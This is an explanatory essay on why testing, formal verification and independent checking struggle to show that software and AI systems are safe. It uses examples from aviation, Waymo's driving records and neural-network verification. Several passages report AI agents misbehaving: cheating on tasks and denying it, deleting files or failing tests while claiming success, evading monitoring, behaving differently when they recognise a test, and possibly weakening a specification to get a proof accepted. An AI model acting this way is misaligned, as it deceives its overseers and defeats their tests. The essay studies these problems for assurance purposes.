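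Trials are not independent if failures tend to come together. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) therefore uses two probabilities, one for a failure in any given run and one for a failure straight after another failure. Runs are independent when the two are equal. If the second probability is 90%, a model of this kind gives a limit of about 9% on the first after 300 clean runs, compared with 1% for independent runs. The copied cheating in Vaid's experiments is an example of this dependence between AI agents.

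Trials can also share a condition that nobody has recorded. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. More hours of testing with a good signal would not have revealed the problem. Engineers can judge whether the trials vary enough only if they know which conditions in the domain matter.

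Missed failures weaken the limit on the failure rate in proportion. If testers notice only half of all failures, 300 clean runs support a limit of 2%, not 1%. The domain also affects what counts as a failure, since a sudden stop may be harmless in a park but dangerous on a motorway. Testers cannot rely on an AI agent's own account of whether its work went well. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

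### Why testing cannot confirm one failure in a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 examined whether any statistical method could avoid the very long test times. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for one failure.

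Faster testing helps only systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. A flight control system already handles about ten inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time. Testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

Another idea is to correct faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability had fallen from 98% per input to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Running several versions of the program side by side doesn't help either, because showing that they almost never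 fail together takes just as much testing. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a lower reliability requirement or give up measuring reliability by experiment, though they call neither option "very appealing".

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it in the light of the results. For an observer who knows nothing beforehand, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

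t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of a thousand more, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first.

Their data from a command and control system also show diminishing returns from debugging. The estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and corrections, and 1,054 after 130. This was less than a fourfold improvement, for almost twelve times the total testing time. Faults that often cause failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find and removing it helps less.

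Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers might build a system this reliable and not know it until after a great deal of use. They attribute this to a shortage of evidence, which better mathematics would not solve.

### Bringing in other evidence

Before testing begins, engineers already know who built the system, how simple the design is and how similar products have performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence counts, but doubt that it can support an extreme claim. Suppose a development method has produced 10 successful systems out of 10. For an observer with no earlier opinion, the probability that the next will succeed is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, which leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the new project is comparable to the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure how comparable they are.

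A second difficulty is that Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Engineers can rarely justify this much detail. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only what they can defend. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with their statement gives the most pessimistic result.

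In a simple case, the assessors are confident to degree θ that the rate is no higher than ε, and they want to show that it is no higher than a less demanding target p. The most pessimistic prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After t clean hours, their confidence that the target has been met is at least

θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt))

Suppose the target is one failure in a million hours and ε is one in ten million. If the assessors start with 90% confidence, they need about 830,000 failure-free hours to reach 95%, compared with 3 million under the basic formula. If they start with 94%, they need about 210,000. If they start with 50%, they need almost 3.3 million, so a prior that weak does not reduce the testing needed.

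The method makes good use of strong evidence from development, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that it could reduce the testing of automated vehicles to a feasible amount. But the reduction comes almost entirely from the initial confidence, so an outside checker should examine the reasons for that confidence as closely as the test records. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, even assessors who start with 90% confidence in a rate ten times lower would need 830 million hours without a failure.

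The third reply is to claim less. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible on a simulator. If the plant needs to be safer than that, its designers must add separate protection. The reactor in Littlewood and Wright's example could tolerate one software failure in 1,000 demands because it also had a simple backup system without software. This seems the soundest of the three replies because it claims only what testing can support, but it works only where designers can add separate protection.

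### What driving records support

Road deaths are rare enough to cause the same problem. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

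Waymo has now covered almost that distance, with 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
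| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts about 1,024, and about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death where it predicts 58. The second count is small, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, about 8.8, is 85% below the benchmark.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the data run from 2021 to 2024, and Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo's rate was higher. Waymo now reports 84% fewer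 injury crashes in Austin than the benchmark, but its figures cover a longer period and leave out crashes without injuries.

Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have 3 or 4 over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo had had none, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, the low end of the human range. With one, the limit would be about 1.7. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

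The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since both usually come from violent crashes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Neither result rules out a rare failure that human drivers don't have and that kills several people at once. The national death rate is also a rough benchmark because it includes motorways and country roads, and Waymo advises against using national averages.

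The mileage comes from many versions of the software, which Waymo pools because separate results would be less precise. It is therefore good evidence about the service over several years, but weaker evidence about the latest version. The stability of the results is somewhat reassuring. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the present 82%, although the benchmarks differ somewhat. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each new version.

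The comparison also leaves out freeways, and its cities get hardly any snow. It therefore offers little guidance on the construction zones that led California to order Waymo off its freeways, or on winter driving in a northern city.

### Cheating rates for AI agents

Tests of AI agents involve far fewer trials, and nobody has measured the operational profile. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives a figure of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and says that testers ran each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free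 up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Differences this large are good evidence that some models cheat much more than others on these tasks, but they do not show how often a model would cheat on a particular company's work. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would see a much higher rate of cheating than the average.

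Repeating the same scenarios reveals little about how a model will behave on new tasks. Suppose a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, however often the testers ran them. If the scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of tasks where the model cheats would still be about 11%, because 1 − 0.05^(1/25) is about 0.11. But Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to reveal misbehaviour, so they are not a random sample, and the true rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

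Cheating rates reported elsewhere vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under ordinary instructions. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. The two percentages have different denominators, but the gap is still so large that a cheating rate for the benchmark should not be quoted without describing the audit. Kouremetis also found that the strictest warning against cheating reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after being told not to.

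Records of real work come closer to an operational profile. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it could not get to work, then announced that it had converted the set of tests. These rates apply to coding by the people in the sample and might differ for other users.

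### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently when its input looks like a test. This problem does not arise with ordinary machinery, because a part such as a wheel bolt holds no more firmly when an inspector is present.

Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people recognised tests of agents more easily than tests in the form of a chat.

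To see the effect on the bound, suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise fails with probability p. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the testers see failures at a rate of only (1 − r)p, and the 95% limit after n clean runs becomes roughly

p ≤ 3/((1 − r)n)

With 300 clean runs and r = 0.8, the limit rises from 1% to 5%. If the model recognises every test (r = 1), no number of clean runs can set a limit.

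This is the worst case, because a model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Needham and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise tests. Even so, testers cannot tell from a clean record whether a model is always safe or safe only when it detects a test. They can reduce r by making their tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real sessions. They also need to estimate r for the particular model and tests to calculate how much evidence of safety 300 clean runs provide.

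## Proving properties of neural networks

Testing can lower the upper bound on a failure rate but never bring it to zero. For some neural networks, engineers can use formal verification, which means treating the network as a mathematical function and proving that it never breaks a stated rule. The proof holds even if the model can recognise when it is being tested, because it is based on the network's weights rather than its behaviour on a particular occasion.

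### What a proof needs

A proof needs an exact description of the system, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. If f is the network, X the set of inputs and Y the set of permitted outputs, the claim is

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

For a pedestrian detector, X might contain every version of a given photograph with slightly altered brightness, and Y every output that reports a pedestrian. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

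A proof covers every input in X, however rare, so unlike a statistical limit from testing, it does not depend on the operational profile. It does not cover inputs outside X, and it no longer applies once the developer retrains the network, because retraining changes f.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons that use the common function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The output is

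y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network layer by layer. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first neuron reaches 1 only when a = 1 and b = 0, and the second only when a = 0 and b = 1, but the method does not account for the two neurons sharing their inputs.

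Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If a ≥ b, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first neuron outputs 0, so y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1.

Better bounds can sometimes make splitting unnecessary. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives

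y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

Here a and b cancel out because the bounds are formulas in the inputs, not just ranges. But linear bounds are not always enough. For example, the bound y ≤ 1 does not prove that y ≤ a + b when a and b are both close to 0, but we can prove it by splitting the problem into two cases. If a ≥ b, then y = a − b, which is at most a + b because b is not negative. The case where a < b works the same way.

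Branch-and-bound combines the two techniques:

1. Calculate a quick bound on the output for the whole set of inputs.
2. If the bound proves the property, stop.
3. If not, split the problem, either by the sign of one neuron's input or by dividing the range of a network input, and calculate a bound for each part.
4. Drop the parts that are proved and keep splitting the others until none remain or a counterexample turns up.

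Random testing can miss errors in the same network. Suppose we wrongly believe that y never exceeds 0.999. The inputs that violate this claim lie in two corners of the input square, which together make up one millionth of its area. A million random tests would miss both corners about 37% of the time, while a verifier that splits the problem into cases would find a counterexample such as a = 1, b = 0.

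### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Each ReLU neuron has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks of this size for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The 45 networks were a prototype replacement for a table of advice, and reduced the memory needed from more than 2 gigabytes to less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers that describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

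The Reluplex tool puts off splitting for as long as it can. It allows a neuron's input and output to disagree for a while, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits the neuron into cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
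|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved | 11 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
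| If the vertical gap is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| If the vertical gap is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input for which the network's advice did not match the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

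Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems based on the same ten properties, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools solved all of them, including the five for which Reluplex had found no answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

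The properties have also become more varied. Some require that small changes to an image leave its label the same. Others require that an estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life moves in the right direction when the inputs change, or that a controller keeps a machine in a safe state. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark, which share their basic design with language models, have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

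The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be, because proving a property for a tiny change to one image can be easy even in a large network. One benchmark contained 60 problems, chosen to range from easy to very hard, from networks that developers had trained specifically to be easier to verify. The best tool solved 38. For these networks, stronger guarantees came with a large loss of accuracy. One network classified 84% of test images correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66% that the answer stayed correct when each pixel value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 parts in 255 classified 57% of images correctly, with proofs for 35%.

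Verifiers, like other programs, contain bugs. The competition's organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. They deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computers that run the networks round their results, so an input very close to the limit may break the rule on one machine and not on another. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

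### Why some networks will stay hard to verify

Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in this case by running the network on the proposed input. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a method that solves all cases of such a problem quickly, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

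The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron is enough to score this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

Each clause gets a score of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up the scores of all n clauses, and extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Its output can then reach about n only if some choice of values makes every clause true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

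Proving that no counterexample exists is the opposite of finding one, and this problem belongs to coNP, the counterpart of the class NP. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

These results do not determine how quickly the running time must grow. Researchers often estimated this using the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with a faster algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a result that was discovered by a Claude model and has a machine-checked proof. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*,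 gives the new running time as 2^O(n/√log n), so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

The refutation weakens one kind of result about verification. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is a simple linear function within each one, so it can be verified by checking every region. With n neurons in each hidden layer, ℓ layers and d inputs, there are up to roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. For an ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, this is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) showed that no method could do essentially better in the worst case if the hypothesis was true. That conclusion may still be correct, but it is no longer proven. The NP-completeness of verification still holds because it does not depend on the hypothesis.

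*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points to a weaker hypothesis that remains plausible and supports slightly weaker limits of the same kind, so researchers may be able to recover most of what they lost.

The new algorithms will not speed up verifiers in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But worst-case running times are a poor guide to how long everyday problems take, as the fast results for ACAS Xu show.

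### Why "gives safe advice" has no formal specification

Even for a network with five inputs and five outputs, experts can choose the wrong property. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached an answer. Katz and colleagues then judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property had been too strict.

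Language is much harder to specify. One competition benchmark, safeNLP, uses small classifiers that sort sentences into two classes. One classifier handles questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other handles medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Each test uses the smallest box that contains the points for a set of generated rewordings of a sentence, and the verifier's task is to prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the same class.

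This proof concerns a safety-related task, but it covers only the classifier, not the step that turns sentences into numbers. The proven property is therefore about points in a 30-dimensional space, which only approximate what people mean. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it.

"Gives safe advice" is even further from a formal property. To prove it, someone would have to define the set Y of safe answers. A developer could write a narrower rule, such as "never recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day", the usual adult limit. But a model could defeat the rule's purpose without naming a dose, by telling someone to finish the packet. It could also follow the rule and harm someone with liver disease, for whom 4 grams may be too much. Whether an answer is safe depends on the reader, so no list of safe answers is enough.

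Developers could train a second model to classify advice as safe or unsafe and use its output as the property to be proved. A proof would then establish only that the second model classifies the advice as safe. If that model is wrong about liver disease, the specification contains the same error.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Katz and colleagues proved properties of the turning advice that ACAS Xu gives, but did not prove that aircraft following the advice would avoid collisions. Proving that would also require a description of how the aircraft move, because whether advice is safe depends on what happens after an aircraft follows it.

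*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes to extend proofs to a system's effects on the world. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the Reluplex paper, is among its authors. The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
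- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead put an upper limit on the probability of failure.

For the park shuttle, the world model would include how pedestrians move and how well the brakes work. The specification might require the shuttle to stop before it reaches anyone its sensors detect 20 metres ahead. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the shuttle stops from 20 km/h in 13.3 metres, so the proof is easy. But if wet leaves halve the braking, the shuttle needs 21 metres to stop and can hit someone. The proof would still be valid, but the world model it relies on would overstate the braking.

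The main objection to the proposal is that a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the model it is based on, and no model includes everything in the world. One of the competition's benchmarks is a small-scale example. Verifiers prove that a neural network controller keeps a drone stable, but a second neural network, trained to imitate the drone's motion, represents the drone in the proof. The proof applies to the real drone only if the imitation is close enough.

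One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. The shuttle's engineers could assume only that the brakes slow it by at least 0.5 metres per second squared, and prove that it always stops within 20 metres. They would have to lower its top speed to 14.4 km/h, but the proof would then also cover wet leaves. Bridge designers already use safety margins in this way. Somebody still has to justify the figure of 0.5, but an outside expert can investigate that narrow question, and a runtime monitor could check the brakes during operation.

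This reply works well for a shuttle but poorly for a chatbot. A world model for medical advice would have to predict what readers do with an answer. Allowing for every possible reaction would rule out nearly every answer, but considering only sensible ones would leave out the people most at risk. Supporters could reply that developers should use such systems only for tasks with well-understood effects. That restriction is reasonable, but it would leave general-purpose models without guarantees.

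Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". They argue that strong assurance requires a thorough understanding of how a component works, which is not currently feasible for AI, and they prefer designs that need less trust in the AI component. This argument is less convincing for small networks, since Reluplex proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks without anyone understanding what their individual neurons do. It is much stronger for large language models, where nobody has that understanding or a comparable proof.

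Engineers can also combine proofs with weaker evidence. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) say that full verification of physical systems with learned components has long been intractable, because the components are hard to analyse, real environments are hard to model, and a small amount of retraining can invalidate all the earlier work. Their tool therefore divides a system into parts and states what each part must deliver and under what assumptions. Engineers can support each statement with a formal proof, simulation tests or a stated assumption, and the tool calculates what the combined evidence supports.

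One of their examples is an automatic braking system that estimates the distance to the car ahead using a radar, a laser sensor, and a neural network that processes camera images, then takes the median of the three estimates. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. Suppose both conditions hold, the true distance is 30 metres, and the two sensors report 29 and 31. If the network reports 80 metres, the median is 31, and if it reports 0, the median is 29. The system's estimate stays within 1 metre of the true distance whatever the network outputs.

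Vin and colleagues could therefore prove the accuracy of the estimate in these conditions and run tests only in the others. With the same amount of computing, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system at once. The approach seems to be the most practical version of the idea for now. It still relies on the sensor makers' guarantees and on a simulator that resembles real roads, but it makes both assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them.

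### When AI agents write the proofs

Writing formal proofs by hand takes a lot of labour, and AI agents could do much of it. AI can already produce major results that pass a machine check. For example, a Claude model discovered Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has a formal proof in the proof checker Lean. Nobody has to trust the model, because Lean checks every step and rejects any that does not follow.

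Making proofs easier to produce could remove some of the difficulties described above. Agents could write a new proof whenever retraining invalidates the old one. They could also prove that the ordinary software around a network, or the verifiers themselves, are correct. But they cannot make every proof short, because unless NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt, some networks have true properties whose shortest proofs are impractically long.

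Proof checkers also do not check whether the statement being proved is the right one. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is easy to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A reader can compare this with a formal version fairly quickly. A proof that a shuttle is safe would need definitions of pedestrians, brakes, weather and harm, and an error in any of them could make the proof useless in practice.

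People need to check formal statements even in pure mathematics. Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement about 3-SAT with the published result and found that it was correct but used a weaker bound than the main theorem. The difference was harmless because the weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but a similar difference in a safety proof could leave out the condition that causes an accident.

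Agents can also help draft specifications and world models, and they may notice conditions people have overlooked. But an agent told to prove that a system is safe could succeed by weakening the specification, much as the coding agents in Vaid's experiments passed a faulty test by cheating. Lean would accept the proof. Developers can reduce this risk by finalizing the specification before the agents start the proof and not letting them edit it. Even with a proof, someone must still compare the world model with measurements of real brakes, roads and people.

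## Independent checking of safety claims

A shuttle's safety proof and its clean test record both depend on choices people made, such as the braking figure used in the proof and the routes used in the tests. People are badly placed to notice flaws in their own choices, so engineers ask someone else to check them.

IEEE 1012, a verification and validation standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, describes three ways a checker can be independent of the developer. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in the development and form their own view of the problem, using their own methods and tools where they can. Managerial independence means they answer to different managers and decide for themselves what to examine. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget. A checker can have one kind without the others. For example, a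 consultancy hired by the developer has its own managers but may hope for another contract from the developer.

### Degrees of independence

DO-178C, the guidance that aviation regulators accept for aircraft software, gives each program a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, and some of those objectives require independent checking.

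| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

Independence here means only that the person who checks a piece of work did not produce it. At levels A and B, someone other than the programmer must confirm that the code meets the detailed requirements, but that person can be a colleague on the same team. Even at level A, 41 of the 71 objectives do not require independence.

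IEC 61508 applies its grades to a different task, the final assessment of whether a system has achieved the necessary safety. For the design and construction of the system, the minimum depends on the integrity level:

| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor | If the design is new, complex or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
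| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

Nobody assigns these levels to general-purpose AI models. Judging by the last column, though, engineers would probably require the stricter option for a large model, because it is new and complex and its developer understands it less well than an aircraft maker understands a wing.

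### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. At Boeing, selected employees who are separate from the designers check the designs on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing still manages and pays these employees.

According to the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. That year Boeing also changed MCAS, the automatic system involved in both later crashes, so that it worked at low speed as well as high speed and could move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

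The inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Both groups therefore assessed a weaker version of the system than the one that went into service. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Pressure on the delegated employees was another problem. A US House committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

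Delegation was only part of the cause, since some FAA staff knew about the change and the information did not reach the right colleagues. A regulator that did all its own checking could make the same mistake, but it would not have depended on people whose careers Boeing controlled. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work and prohibited managers from interfering with that work.

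### Why separate checkers make the same mistakes

Checkers with no ties to the builder can still overlook the same things the builder did. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

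Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs. The programs were good individually, failing on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on some of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on only about 126 inputs.

The program had to compare angles, and several students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of the angles instead. Comparing cosines is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Although the students had not copied from each other, they had all found the same part of the problem difficult, which is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee's variance term measures.

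Language models have more in common than these students did, because their developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

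This matters for developers who use one model to check another. Suppose each model gets 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the checker would also fail on 10% of the questions the first model got wrong, and would choose the same wrong answer about a third of the time. It would therefore confirm about 3% of the first model's errors. Now suppose the checker fails on half of those questions and chooses the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then confirms 30% of the errors.

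*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found a related problem. Models that act as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A judge from another company is therefore not necessarily independent, and its errors need to be compared with those of the model it judges. A checker that uses a different method, such as examining a model's internal activity instead of its answers, is less likely to share that model's blind spots.

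Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is not independent in any of the senses above, because Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment is about Claude models.

### What an outside checker of an AI developer needs

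An outside checker needs access to the relevant evidence, a claim that the evidence could refute, enough expertise to judge the evidence, and freedom to publish the result.

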